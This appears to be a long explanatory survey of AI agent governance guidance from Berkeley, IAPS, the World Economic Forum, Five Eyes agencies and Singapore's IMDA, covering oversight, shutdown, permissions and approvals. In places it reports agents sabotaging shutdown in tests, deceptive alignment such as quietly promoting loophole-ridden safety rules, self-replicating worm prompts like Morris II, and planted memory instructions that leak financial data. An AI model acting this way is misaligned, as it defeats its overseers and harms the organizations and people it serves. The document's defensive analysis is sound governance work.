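Malicious prompts may spread from agent to agent like a computer worm. *AI Agent Governance*, a 2025 field guide by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), describes a demonstration called Morris II, in which researchers wrote a prompt that made AI email assistants pass it on to other assistants.

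The profile's most extensive guidance covers loss of control. This category includes agents that act faster than anyone can monitor them, undermine attempts to stop them, or copy themselves to other machines. It also includes deceptive alignment, in which an agent behaves well in tests while pursuing different aims. In one example, an agent that helps draft its own safety rules quietly promotes rules with loopholes.

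NIST had left speculative risks out of its 2024 profile, but the Berkeley profile included several that were largely speculative when the researchers wrote it. OpenAI later disclosed that its agents had exchanged credentials and attack methods. This supports the concern about covert coordination, but it is not evidence that agents will copy themselves to escape control.

### Oversight, shutdown and permissions

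NIST's framework recommends that an organization define how people will oversee an AI system, and the profile suggests when they should step in. Under outcome Map 3.5, the profile recommends checkpoints with set triggers, according to *Kill Switches Don’t Work If the Agent Writes the Policy*, a critique posted on Stanford Law School's website in March 2026. Some triggers are quantities, such as how long the agent has worked unsupervised or how many calls it has made to other software. Others depend on the kind of request, such as one outside the agent's agreed scope.

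The Berkeley profile describes three tiers of oversight, with automated monitoring for routine actions, human review for anomalies and high-stakes decisions, and a senior committee for the most critical issues. In lower-stakes settings, a "guardian agent" can do the first round of monitoring. Shavit and colleagues had already warned that a malicious prompt that hijacks the working agent may also hijack the monitor when it reads the same text. Using the same model as a monitor could also at least double the computing cost, which gives competing companies a reason to cut back on monitoring.

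The guidance on shutdown comes under Govern 1.7 and Manage 2.4. An organization should set up automatic emergency shutdowns that trigger when an agent crosses a risk threshold or reaches data outside its authority, and keep manual shutdown as a last resort. It should also make sure the agent cannot bypass a shutdown, since models have sabotaged shutdown mechanisms in some tests. A shutdown can be partial, removing particular abilities or permissions while the agent keeps running. Before restarting the agent, the organization should find out what went wrong and fix it.

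The profile recommends least-privilege access to tools and data, secure methods of delegation, and dividing complex tasks to limit the damage one compromised agent can do. If people cannot follow an agent's reasoning well enough, the profile recommends treating the agent as untrusted, without assuming it is malicious, and running it in a sandbox under strict monitoring.

The server maintenance agent shows how graded shutdown could work. Suppose it installs security updates overnight through four sub-agents, each responsible for 50 servers. The company might set these responses:

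| Trigger | Response |
|---|---|
| One server fails to restart | The system alerts the engineer on duty, and work continues |
| Three servers in a row fail under one sub-agent | That sub-agent loses permission to install updates but can still read logs and report |
| Any agent tries to open the customer database | The system stops all the agents and revokes their credentials |

Without these rules, a faulty update that disables every server it is installed on could take down all 200. With them, each sub-agent stops installing after its third failure, so the company loses at most 12 servers. Counting failures across all four sub-agents could stop the update sooner. Because the shutdown is only partial, the sub-agents can still report which update they installed, which helps the engineer find the cause.

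The profile supplies the structure, which NIST's framework does not, but the company's engineers still have to choose the numbers in the table, including how many failures to allow.

### The critique on Stanford Law School's site

The post on Stanford Law School's site calls the profile the most comprehensive public framework for managing the risks of agents, but objects that the recommended controls assume agents work in separate, reviewable steps. The author promotes a rival catalogue of 48 controls and suggests some of them to fill each gap, but gives no test results for them.

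#### Checkpoints

The post argues that the checkpoints in Map 3.5 come too late. An agent writing a report might search, retrieve data, hand part of the work to another agent and revise the result before its number of calls reaches the threshold. By then it would already have made the important decisions. The post proposes that a person authorize sensitive actions before they happen.

This objection applies when the harm possible between two reviews is too great to accept. If one action can cause harm of at most *d*, and a person reviews the work after every *n* actions, the harm between reviews can reach *n* × *d*. A checkpoint after every ten updates is reasonable if a bad update takes one server offline, since the company would lose at most ten servers. The same checkpoint is useless if one action can delete the only copy of a database, because the data could be gone before anyone reviews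 the work.

But the profile also includes earlier controls. PPC Land reports that it calls for mandatory human review of high-risk actions, human approval of communications to outsiders, and a check of the agent's plan before the agent acts on it. A request outside the agent's scope can also trigger a review before anyone grants it. Each tool call passes through software that can hold it, so the agent's work can be paused. The objection therefore applies to relying on time limits and call counts, but not to the profile's whole approach to oversight.

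Checking the maintenance agent's plan may not cover what it does after an update fails, because the agent then plans again and may choose different steps. Checks on individual tool calls would cover those steps too.

#### Sub-agents

The objection about shutdown is harder to answer. If each of the four sub-agents starts four more, the system has 1 + 4 + 16 = 21 agents, and stopping the one at the top may leave 20 running. According to the post, Manage 2.4 is written as if there were only one agent to stop. PPC Land's long description of the shutdown guidance does not mention sub-agents either. Yet OpenAI had recommended in a 2023 white paper that users be able to shut down every sub-agent too.

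The profile does recommend withdrawing an agent's access to resources. If all 21 agents use one account, the company can disable them together by revoking that account's credentials, but sharing an account conflicts with the principle of least privilege. If each agent has its own credentials, the company must also record which agent started which, so that it can revoke the credentials of a whole branch at once.

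This works only where the company has control. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) distinguishes agents inside one organization, agents on a platform several organizations share, and agents on the open internet. An organization can govern its internal agents by itself, but on a shared platform it depends on common rules, and on the open internet it relies on infrastructure it does not control. If the maintenance agent had asked a supplier's agent to replace a faulty component, the company could cut off contact but might not be able to cancel the work.

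An abrupt stop can also do damage by leaving servers half updated. Shavit and colleagues suggest that an agent prepare a fallback before it starts. In their example, an agent stops after sending two of five meeting invitations, and a script prepared in advance can warn those two people that the meeting may not happen. The maintenance agent could have a script ready to return any half-updated server to its previous version.

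#### Permissions

The post is least convincing on permissions. It points out that the profile recognizes, under Map 3.3, that an agent's scope can expand and contract with its objectives, but argues that the recommended permissions assume a scope that someone can define in advance. For instance, the maintenance agent might find that an update fails because a backup disk is full, and then need access to the backup system.

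The alternative in the post is to check each action against approved boundaries as it happens, and to compare intended with approved actions in a dry run. These checks would enforce a limited scope more reliably, but someone would still have to define and approve that scope beforehand. The profile also allows some change during operation, since a trigger can withdraw permissions while the agent is working.

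Expanding permissions automatically would be riskier because an attacker could invent a reason for the agent to need more. If the maintenance agent has to stop and ask for access to the backups, the company loses some time but still decides whether to grant it.

#### The profile's stated limits

The post's wider complaint is that the profile identifies risks without specifying controls in enough detail. The profile itself acknowledges that methods for measuring deception, long-term harm and unexpected behaviour among several agents are still underdeveloped, and that researchers do not use the same categories for agents. It adds that managing the risks of agents takes more resources than managing those of general-purpose AI, and that competition may tempt companies to spend less. A small company is therefore unlikely to follow all of the advice, even where it is specific.

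### The IAPS field guide and the World Economic Forum

The IAPS guide surveys possible measures for the whole field rather than instructing one organization. It groups them by the outcome they are meant to achieve:

- Alignment measures aim to make an agent act on the intentions and interests of those it serves.
- Control measures restrict its actions, stop it or reverse what it has done.
- Visibility measures let people see what it is doing, for example through activity logs and agent IDs.
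- Security and robustness measures protect it from attack and keep it reliable in difficult conditions.
- Societal integration measures deal with inequality, concentrated power and accountability, for example through liability rules and schemes to give people fair access to agents.

*AI Agent Governance* also groups technical measures by whether they apply to the model, the software around it, or the wider environment of payment systems, websites and other agents. For example, both the agent's developer and a payment service could help enforce a rule that agents may not spend above a limit without human approval.

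In 2025, IAPS described the field as in its infancy, and the guide warned that most of the proposed measures were largely untested. Researchers have since tested a few, such as making one agent in a team responsible for safety. The guide's description of what agents can do has become outdated faster. Its figures date from December 2024, when agents in one set of tests completed fewer than 20% of the tasks that would take a person an hour or more.

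*AI Agents in Action* (2025), by the World Economic Forum and the consultancy Capgemini, is mainly for organizations that want to adopt agents. It classifies an agent by its function, role, predictability, autonomy, authority, use case and environment. Authority means what the agent has permission to do, which is close to the idea of action-space. A robot vacuum cleaner has medium autonomy and low authority because it finds its own way around a home but can only sense, move and clean. A personal assistant that can reach several accounts and act for its user needs much more scrutiny, according to a separate summary (World Economic Forum, 2025). Separating authority from autonomy avoids the main weakness of a single scale such as L0 to L5.

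The report compares adopting an agent to hiring an employee. The agent starts in a sandbox, moves to real work under close monitoring, and gets more freedom only after it has proved reliable. The maintenance agent might first update copies of the servers, then five real ones with approval for each, and eventually all 200. In May 2026 the World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action* (2026) followed with a playbook for turning company policy into a specific mandate for each deployment.

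All three publications recommend limits on an agent's access, activity logs, sandboxes, testing and some way of identifying agents. They differ more in their readers and in what they add:

| | Berkeley profile | IAPS field guide | World Economic Forum report |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Main readers** | Developers, deployers, evaluators and regulators | Researchers and policymakers | Organizations adopting agents |
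| **Basis for sorting** | NIST's four functions and six autonomy levels | Five outcomes | Seven features of the agent and its setting |
| **Distinctive advice** | Set triggers for review and graded shutdown | Liability rules and fair access to agents | Greater autonomy in stages, as the agent proves reliable |

The Forum and the Berkeley researchers also disagree about how much to trust an agent because it has behaved well. The Forum's approach depends on an agent continuing to behave as it did under close monitoring. The profile warns that models can recognize when someone is testing them, and recommends outside restrictions where people cannot follow an agent's reasoning. Even if the maintenance agent deceived no one, 100 uneventful nights would be weak evidence of how it would respond to an attack, or how it would behave after the company replaced its model.

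A company can use both approaches if it keeps autonomy separate from authority. After those 100 nights, it could let the maintenance agent install routine updates without approval, which saves the engineers the most time. The agent would still have no access to the customer database, because a good record with updates doesn't mean it needs the data.

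## The Five Eyes guidance: agents as a security problem

Security engineers limit what employees and programs can do, even those that have always behaved well. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, published on 1 May 2026 by the Australian Signals Directorate and its Five Eyes partners, applies this principle to agents. It describes AI systems as "fundamentally IT systems" that run on ordinary software and hardware, communicate over networks and face many of the usual threats. A company should therefore manage an agent's risks within its existing security programme rather than a separate one.

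This approach uses staff, tools and emergency procedures that the company already has. It also works when nobody knows what went wrong. Many companies don't let the employee who adds a supplier to the accounts also pay that supplier, which limits the damage from theft, mistakes and stolen passwords. Similarly, an agent without access to the payment system cannot pay the wrong person, whether an attacker has misled it or it has misread an invoice.

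AI developers broadly agree. The *FMF Issue Brief on Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, recommends that deployers use established controls such as sandboxing and least privilege. It adds that developers still have work to do to defend against prompt injection.

The comparison with ordinary IT is also weakest for prompt injection. A database can receive a command and a customer's data separately, so a well-written program never runs the data as a command. Language models enforce no such boundary, according to David C, an official of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) quoted in TechRadar's *Prompt injection attacks might 'never be properly mitigated' UK NCSC warns*. He argues in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks* that organizations should reduce the likelihood and impact of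 attacks rather than hope for a complete fix. If the remaining risk is unacceptable for a system, a language model may be the wrong tool for it.

The joint guidance says that, until security practices and standards mature, organizations should assume that agents may behave unexpectedly and should put resilience, reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency.

### Design and development

The guidance contains more than 100 recommendations, grouped by stage but not ranked by importance. The design recommendations are mainly for developers. Each agent should have its own verifiable identity, and the system should refuse access to any agent missing from a trusted registry. Developers should also give different functions to different agents and control what passes between them.

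For development, the guidance suggests giving agents separate roles, such as orchestrator, reader and actuator (the agent that carries out actions). No agent should be able to change its own permissions, and any authority it delegates should expire. Developers should keep earlier versions of the system so they can return to one that behaved properly.

The agencies treat short-lived credentials as a prerequisite for using agents at all. A thief can use a stolen password or digital key until it expires, so one that expires when the job ends may be useful for only a few minutes instead of months.

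The agencies recommend approval by several agents for moderate-stakes actions, and by both several agents and a person for high-stakes actions. Approval by several agents is weaker protection than it sounds, because the same hidden instruction may mislead all of them, even if they run on different models.

### Deployment and operation

In the later stages, vendors and the organizations that run agents should introduce an agent with limited access and autonomy, expand both as evaluations justify it, and reduce them after failures. They should also isolate agents from one another and deny them write access to logs. *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the NCSC gave similar advice on sandboxing and access controls in August 2026.

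Without write access, the agent in the agencies' patching scenario could not have deleted the firewall logs. The agencies also recommend holding any request to delete logs until a person has reviewed it.

During operation, a central service should check an agent's identity and permissions at each request. If a manager withdraws the agent's access to contracts at noon, the service rejects a request for them at 12:01.

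System designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need human approval. Otherwise an attacker who manipulates the agent into classifying a payment as routine may also get it to skip human approval.

Help Net Security's *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control* describes one way to enforce limits outside the model, proposed by Gee Rittenhouse of Amazon Web Services and Eric Johnson of the SANS Institute, a security training organization. They want software to apply the user's permissions when it retrieves data, so that an attacker cannot trick the model into revealing records the user isn't allowed to see, because the model never receives them.

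### Stopping the procurement fraud

In the agencies' procurement scenario, an attacker takes over a minor tool and uses it to make an overprivileged agent change contracts and approve payments. The recommendations would break the chain in several places:

| Weak link | Recommendation | Effect on the fraud |
|---|---|---|
| One agent can read email, change contracts and approve payments | Separate roles | The agent that reads the tool's messages has no power to pay |
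| The company reviews permissions only once | Authorization at each request | The system can refuse a payment that breaks current rules |
| The minor tool can influence the agent | Isolation, and regular checks of approved tools | The attacker may not reach the agent, or the company may discover the altered tool |
| The agent approves payments and contract changes alone | Approval rules set by people | A manager sees a large payment or contract change before it takes effect |
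| Other agents trust the procurement agent | Controls on what passes between agents | They check its output before acting on it |
| The logs show a trusted agent at work | Independent monitoring, and records of tool use | Investigators can trace the payment back to the tool |
| The altered contracts remain in force | Reversible actions | Staff can restore the earlier text |

Separating roles and requiring human approval would help most here, because both work even when an attacker has misled the agent. Separation fails if the paying agent acts on whatever the reading agent passes on, so the system also has to check each payment against the order and the supplier's known bank details.

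Short-lived credentials would help less, because the attacker asks the agent to use its own credentials instead of stealing them. But if the agent receives payment rights only for an approved purchase, the attacker has to wait for such a purchase or trick the agent into requesting those rights.

Logs that the agent cannot alter would not have been enough to expose the fraud, because the original records were accurate but did not show where the requests came from.

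An approval threshold also needs a limit on the number or total value of payments. If the agent can pay up to 2,000 euros without approval, an attacker could split a 100,000-euro fraud into 50 payments that no manager would see. A limit of ten payments a day would hold the loss to 20,000 euros a day, or 60,000 euros if the company took three days to notice. Rollback would not recover that money, because restoring an earlier version of the agent does not reverse a bank transfer.

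Graduated autonomy would have protected the company mainly in the early months. In the scenario, the attacker arrives after other agents have started relying on the procurement agent, by which time the company might already have given it more freedom.

### Tracing hazards through the whole system

The procurement company considered the tool low-risk because it examined the tool by itself. To avoid this mistake, the agencies recommend System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that looks for accidents caused by interactions as well as by broken parts. It has four steps:

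1. Define the losses to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. For the procurement company, one loss is money paid to a fraudster, and the hazard is a payment that no authorized person wanted.
2. Draw the control structure, showing who or what directs each part and what information comes back. Managers set rules for the agent, the agent instructs the payment system, and tools and other agents supply information.
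3. Examine how each control action could be unsafe. An action can cause harm when a controller takes it, fails to take it, takes it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or stops it too soon or continues it too long. The agent might approve a false invoice, fail to pay for urgent supplies, pay before the goods arrive, or keep a regular payment going after the contract ends.
4. Work out what could lead to each unsafe action. The agent might approve a false invoice because a tool sent it a forged request.

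In the fourth step, the analyst notices the minor tool because it supplies information to an agent that can spend money. The company could then require independent confirmation of any request that arrives through the tool.

STPA-Sec extends the method to deliberate attacks. A related method, Causal Analysis using System Theory (CAST), works backwards from an incident to its causes. The agencies recommend all three without reporting how well they work on AI agents. STPA is difficult to apply to agents because an agent that creates sub-agents or finds new tools changes the control structure after the analyst has drawn it. The company would have to restrict such changes or repeat the analysis.

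### The advice to keep to low-risk tasks

The guidance's strictest advice is that organizations "should only use agentic AI for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". Yet its introduction opens by noting that agents increasingly operate in critical infrastructure and defence and support mission-critical capabilities. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Careful adoption of agentic AI* (2026, last modified in September) opens with the same point. Businesses were racing to adopt agents when the advice came out, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

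Taken literally, the rule would make parts of the guidance unnecessary, because a company that kept its agents away from high-stakes work would not need approval procedures for high-stakes actions. The guidance's conclusion is milder and recommends that organizations begin with low-risk tasks and deploy agents incrementally. The announcement by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, 2026) leaves out the rule and warns only against broad or unrestricted access.

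The document is more consistent if we read low-risk tasks as a starting point. In a note of 24 July, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) advised organizations to start with lower-risk uses before expanding an agent's autonomy, privileges and scope. But after the gym booking incident, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) told individuals to restrict agents to low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and did not mention expanding the agents' use later.

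If nobody can eliminate prompt injection, there is a good argument for keeping agents out of work where one successful attack would be intolerable. The agencies also point out that an agent may not be the best way to do even a repetitive task, and that a company might reduce or abolish a low-value process instead.

But the risk of a task is hard to judge from its description. Booking a fitness class sounds harmless, yet a stranger lost a place on a waiting list as a result. Elsewhere in the guidance, the agencies recommend a better test, which is to classify an agent's actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility. By that test, drafting a purchase order is low-risk but sending it may not be, even though both are part of the same task.

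Australia's own public service is preparing for wider use of agents. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Agentic AI addendum to the AI technical standard for Australian Government* advises government bodies on implementing them. According to Digital Watch's *Australia issues guidance for government use of agentic AI*, the addendum identifies potential benefits in high-volume administration and calls for human oversight, continuous evaluation and ways to roll systems back. Such administrative work can involve sensitive personal records, so it would be difficult to confine these agents to non-sensitive tasks.

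### Later advice on cyber defence

The low-risk rule fits least well with the Australian agency's advice to defenders. In May 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) said AI could significantly improve cyber security but could not replace the fundamentals. By 24 July, it was calling agents a potential "force multiplier" for defenders.

Another July update, by the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), explains why the harness matters. The harness is the software around one or more models that plans tasks, connects tools, checks results and coordinates agents. With a good harness, mid-range models can match the results of the best models, so an organization can find flaws in its systems without the most advanced model. Microsoft's harness, MDASH, coordinates more than 100 specialized agents that look for vulnerabilities, debate them and prove that an attacker could exploit them.

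Attackers can use the same technology, so the update says that defenders will have the advantage only if they adopt these tools at least as quickly as attackers do, and can verify and fix the flaws the tools find. The rule of using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks accounts for the danger of using an agent but not of going without one. It is also hard to reconcile with the update's advice, since a list of unpatched flaws is among the most sensitive documents a company has.

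A company can reduce the conflict by limiting what the agent may do. It could let the agent read a copy of the code and test repairs in a sandbox, while engineers decide which repairs to release. The engineers then become the bottleneck. If the agent finds 500 genuine flaws and the team can fix 20 a week, fixing them all will take 25 weeks.

In September 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate's *ASD releases new guidance on the agentic AI harnesses* announced further guidance on how the harness affects security, governance and operational risk. iTnews' *ASD says prompt injection in AI cannot be fixed* reports that the agency is urging organizations to put controls in the harness. The harness can block a dangerous tool call as well as make a modest model more capable, so companies need to test it as carefully as they test the model.

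### What a security approach leaves out

A procurement agent could follow every permission rule and still treat suppliers unfairly, for example by rejecting small firms because their invoices do not look like those of large ones. The joint guidance recommends monitoring for signs of bias but does not explain how to measure it or how much is unacceptable.

The guidance also gives little attention to outsiders. If the attacker in the procurement scenario altered an honest supplier's contract, that supplier could lose money too. The guidance tells organizations to assign responsibility for errors and define legal accountability, but gives the supplier no procedure for complaining, appealing or claiming compensation.

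A security approach can also lead officials to misjudge an incident that does not look like an attack. The *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, from Australia's Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, examined an OpenAI incident that affected Services Australia, a government agency. It found that the government's procedures were well designed for malicious cyber activity but not for novel incidents of this kind. Officials were unsure how new the incident was, so they did not consider its wider policy and regulatory implications early enough. The review also criticized how OpenAI disclosed the incident and recommended that the government consider mandatory reporting with deadlines.

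The same review found that existing security fundamentals remain essential, which supports the case for a narrow document. Cyber security agencies know how to protect systems but have no special expertise in fair purchasing or compensation. Their recommendations also raise questions that engineers can test, such as whether an agent can access the payroll. Fairness is harder to test because people first have to agree on what it requires. A fairness rule also does little good if an attacker can make the agent ignore it.

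The agencies do not present their guidance as complete, and they list NIST's AI Risk Management Framework among further resources. They also treat security as more than defence against attackers. The joint guidance covers agents that take harmful shortcuts, and the Australian Signals Directorate has issued a separate alert, *Risks of AI misalignment to Australian organisations*.

This division of labour depends on somebody else taking responsibility for the risks outside security. A company's security team can restrict the procurement agent's access to payments, but the purchasing department has to check whether the agent unfairly rejects small suppliers and give those suppliers a way to challenge its decisions.

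## Singapore's framework: duties for organizations that deploy agents

Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI covers more than security. IMDA wrote it for the whole organization that deploys an agent, from the executives who approve its use to the staff who work with it. Josephine Teo, the Minister for Digital Development and Information, announced the first version in Davos on 22 January 2026. According to MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), a statement from Teo's ministry, it was the world's first comprehensive guide to deploying agents responsibly. Version 1.5 appeared in May, and IMDA updated it in June.

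The framework's premise is that the organization deploying an agent chooses what it may do, so the organization should limit the agent beforehand and answer for its actions afterwards. Senior minister of state Jasmin Lau told Parliament in November, "Agents can act for us, but they cannot answer for us," according to AsiaOne's *Who answers for AI agents?* (2026).

One practical reason to give the deployer these duties is that it knows its own business and controls what the agent can access. Suppose a letting agency wants an AI agent to read tenants' messages, book repairs and pay contractors. The laboratory that trained the model knows nothing about the flats or the contractors, and a legislator cannot say whether 200 Singapore dollars is a sensible limit for a repair that nobody has approved. The agency is better placed to set that limit, and it can keep the agent away from most of its money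 even if the model turns out to be unreliable.

IMDA groups its advice under four headings, which it calls dimensions:

1. Assess and bound the risks upfront. The letting agency decides whether the task suits an agent, and which tools and data the agent can reach.
2. Make humans meaningfully accountable. It decides who is responsible for the agent and which actions need a person's approval.
3. Implement technical controls and processes. It builds in safeguards, tests the agent, introduces it gradually and monitors it.
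4. Enable end-user responsibility. It tells tenants what the agent can do and trains the staff who work with it.

An organization should return to the earlier steps when something goes wrong. If a letting agency's AI agent books the same plumber twice, for example, the agency may need to narrow the agent's permissions as well as correct the booking.

### What makes an agent risky

Like NIST, IMDA treats risk as a combination of likelihood and impact. It lists the features of an agent that tend to raise each:

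| Raises | Factor | Lower-risk example | Higher-risk example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impact | Domain | Summarizes internal meetings | Carries out financial transactions |
| Impact | Access to sensitive data | Sees only public information | Sees customers' personal data |
| Impact | Scope of actions | Can only read a database | Can change the database |
| Impact | Reversibility | Schedules meetings | Sends emails to outsiders |
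| Likelihood | Autonomy | Follows a set procedure | Chooses every step itself |
| Likelihood | Task complexity | Picks out action points from a transcript | Applies a subtle data-sharing policy to outside requests |
| Likelihood | Third-party operation | The organization runs the agent and can see how it works | A vendor runs the agent and discloses little |
| Likelihood | System complexity | One agent works through fixed steps | Several agents decide together or hand over tasks |
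| Both | Access to external systems | Uses a knowledge base that trusted staff maintain | Reads the open web and sends data to outside services |

External access creates risk in two ways. Material from outside can carry an attack, and an agent with an outside connection can leak data or disrupt someone else's service. Permanent memory makes access to sensitive data even riskier because the agent may keep the data from one session to the next.

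The letting agency's agent has several of the higher-risk features. Its instructions come partly from tenants' messages, and it makes payments that are hard to reverse. The company could lower the impact by letting the agent book repairs but not pay for them. IMDA also points out that some tasks suit a fixed procedure better than an agent, so the company could use a conventional program for simple work such as monthly rent reminders.

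IMDA also recommends taint tracing, which means mapping how untrusted data can travel through a system. Here the map would show a path from a tenant's message, through the agent, to the company's bank account.

The factors have no weights or scores, so two companies could rate the same agent differently. IMDA also lets each organization decide how much residual risk to accept, as NIST does.

### Built-in limits and written instructions

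IMDA prefers software-enforced limits over instructions in a prompt, particularly for higher-risk actions. One reason is consistency, since different users may word the same instruction differently. If the letting agency always wants a quote before a repair, it can design the workflow so that the booking tool stays locked until a quote arrives.

Fixed rules do not suit every risk. For example, abusive or other harmful content takes too many forms for a list of banned words to catch, so a second model may detect it better. Where a limit is less reliable, IMDA advises adding closer monitoring or human review.

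Terminal 3, a Hong Kong data privacy company, builds strict limits into its payroll agent. Before each monthly run, the human resources director issues a digital credential that sets which employee records the agent can use, which expenses it can accept and the maximum total it can transfer. Secure hardware checks every action and blocks any that the credential doesn't allow. The agent works with reference codes and never receives salaries or bank details, so an attacker cannot trick it into revealing them.

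The agent can transfer at most the total of base salaries plus a margin. With base salaries of $200,000 and a 5% margin, the limit would be $210,000, even if an attacker's message persuaded the agent to send more. False expense claims worth $10,000 could still get through if each met the rules on categories and daily amounts. A person still has to choose good limits, which the hardware then enforces exactly.

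Bank of Singapore, a subsidiary of the bank OCBC, instead limits what its agents can decide. The agents read tax filings and company reports, and draft a memo on where a customer's wealth came from. They start only when a set workflow calls them, and each has a narrow job, such as extracting figures or checking a draft. People verify the extracted figures and approve the final memo.

### Dayos and its three tiers

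The most detailed example of sorting tasks by risk comes from Dayos, a Singapore automation company. It replaced its software for tracking internal IT requests with an agent that reads every request and either resolves it or passes it to a person. The change took 45 days and saves US$121,000 a year in licence fees.

Before the agent went live, Dayos scored each type of ticket on three questions:

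- Severity: how bad would it be if the agent got this wrong?
- Reversibility: can someone undo the action?
- Feasibility of oversight: is it realistic for a person to review each step?

The scores put each type of ticket in one of three tiers:

| Tier | Share of tickets | Examples | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: low severity, fully reversible | 60% | Password resets, access requests, status inquiries | Resolve the ticket without an engineer |
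| 2: moderate severity, partly reversible | 30% | Changes to the list of accounts, failed connections between programs | Diagnose the problem and propose a fix, which an engineer must approve |
| 3: high severity, hard to reverse | 10% | Releases of live software, security changes, changes to permissions | Nothing |

In Tier 1, the agent proposes a solution and the user confirms it or objects, until the ticket can be closed. The agent records its reasoning and a confidence score, and a reviewer audits a sample biweekly. In Tier 2, the agent checks logs, queries connected systems and writes up the probable cause before an engineer decides. Dayos may later automate some Tier 3 actions within limits, if safeguards such as real-time anomaly detection prove effective.

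Of every 1,000 tickets, the agent resolves 600 alone and investigates another 300 for the engineers, who handle the last 100 without it. This spares the engineers most of the routine work and keeps them in charge of the changes that could do lasting damage.

Tier 1 is less safe than its label suggests. Dayos can withdraw access that the agent granted by mistake, but an impostor may already have used it to read data. The person who makes the request also confirms the agent's proposal, so confirmation catches misunderstandings but not fraud. None of the three questions covers how likely an action is to go wrong or attract an attacker. Adding a question about this might move some access requests to Tier 2.

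### MSD and OpenClaw

MSD, a drug company with 75,000 employees, sorts whole agents instead of tasks into five levels of agency, taking into account an agent's permissions, the data it can reach and how closely people oversee it. Agents at the lower levels go through a quick review, and those in the middle need an impact assessment. Those at higher levels also need a review by the company's IT architecture team, with testing where appropriate. MSD is adding runtime enforcement of company policy before it allows agents at the highest levels.

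Dayos varies an agent's freedom by ticket, while MSD uses an agent's level to decide how much scrutiny it gets before launch. MSD's method is easier to apply across a large company with many agents, but less precise for an agent that mostly answers questions and occasionally changes records. By default, MSD also confines an agent built into another company's software to that software, because the vendor may not have tested the agent elsewhere.

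Dayos and MSD grant an agent powers as they judge it ready, whereas users of the open-source assistant OpenClaw have to remove powers it starts with. By default, OpenClaw can open any file that the account that installed it can open. It may also follow instructions from anyone who posts in a chat channel it is connected to. IMDA's *Responsible Deployment of OpenClaw* (2026) reports that a public database listed more than 400 vulnerabilities related to OpenClaw by late April, over ten of them critical. By mid-February, researchers had found more than 800 malicious add-ons in OpenClaw's public marketplace.

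IMDA advises against using the open-source version for critical systems, financial transactions or sensitive data. Users should run it on a separate device or cloud account, without administrator rights, and create several narrow agents instead of one that can do everything. They should keep the off switch, network rules and logging where the agent cannot change them. The agent should not hold real passwords or keys, but can send a placeholder that a separate service replaces with the real key.

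Users should then check these limits by asking the agent to do forbidden things. After an attack, they should rebuild the system from a clean copy, because a restart does not clear the agent's memory. In one of IMDA's examples, an attacker plants two harmless-looking instructions at different times, the first to gather financial data in one place and the second to copy any such collection to an outside backup. The agent leaks the data the next time it prepares a financial report.

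Most of this advice protects the agent's owner. It might have done little to help the gym member who lost a place on a waiting list. The assistant's owner would have given it access to the gym's website anyway, and might have thought a class booking too minor to need approval.

### Approval by people

IMDA lists four kinds of action that should wait for a person. For the letting agency, they might be:

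- High-stakes actions, such as turning down a tenant's report of a gas leak
- Irreversible actions, such as paying a contractor
- Unusual actions, such as accepting a quote at three times the normal price
- Actions a user has chosen to control, such as any repair above a landlord's own limit

A request for approval should be short and make the risk clear, without long logs or raw data. Tencent's coding agent, CodeBuddy, explains complex commands in plain language. Before backing up a database, for example, it tells the user where it will save the copy and that the original will stay unchanged.

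The kind of response a person can give should also suit the decision. They can simply accept or reject a request to open a database, but may need to edit a complicated plan. For high-risk actions, the organization can require written reasons. If no one is available to approve an action, the system should refuse it.

Too many requests for approval can make people careless, so CodeBuddy reads files without asking, and its permission to edit them lasts for one session. Users can permanently approve a type of command, but CodeBuddy asks again if a later command looks suspicious, for instance because it also writes an unexpected file. GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency, lets its programmers run agents in a sandbox where some commands need no approval.

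Reviewers also need to know the subject matter and the mistakes the agent typically makes. X0PA, which sells recruitment software, trains recruiters to watch for candidates with unusual careers, which its agents may misread. Recruiters and hiring managers keep control of shortlists and final choices.

IMDA suggests tracking two figures to check whether human approval still works. One is the override rate, which is how often reviewers reject or change what the agent proposes. A low rate may mean that they approve everything. The other is the reviewers' response time, because very quick answers may be a sign of fatigue or automation bias. An organization can also look for reviewers whose decisions differ sharply from their colleagues'.

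A low override rate may mean that the reviewer is missing errors or that the agent makes few. If 2% of an agent's proposals are wrong, a perfect reviewer would have a 36% chance of seeing no errors in 50 requests (0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.364). Over 500 requests the chance falls to about 0.004%, so a reviewer who had rejected nothing by then would almost certainly have missed something. A company rarely knows its agent's true error rate, but it could check the reviewer by occasionally inserting a proposal it knows to be wrong.

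### Rollout and users

IMDA advises organizations to introduce agents gradually, starting with experienced users, trusted tools or less important systems. GovTech did all three with its coding agents. In October 2025 it gave two of them to its own staff only, for use on low-risk systems and without Model Context Protocol connections to outside tools. During this first phase it built central logging and a way to connect to approved tools. The second phase extends the agents to programmers in other government bodies, and later to outside contractors.

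The fourth dimension distinguishes people who deal with an organization's agent from those who use one in their own work. The first group mainly needs information. The letting agency should tell tenants that they are writing to an agent, what it can decide, how it uses their data and whom to contact if they disagree with a decision. Workday, a business software company, gives factsheets to users of its internal agents, which also state what an agent cannot do, such as decide whom to promote.

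Employees who work with agents also need training, and IMDA warns that they may lose skills they no longer practise. If the agent chose every contractor for two years, new staff at the letting agency might never learn to judge a quote. They would then be poor reviewers of the agent's choices and unable to take over when it failed. IMDA recommends identifying the core skills of each job and making sure people still use them.

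### What version 1.5 changed

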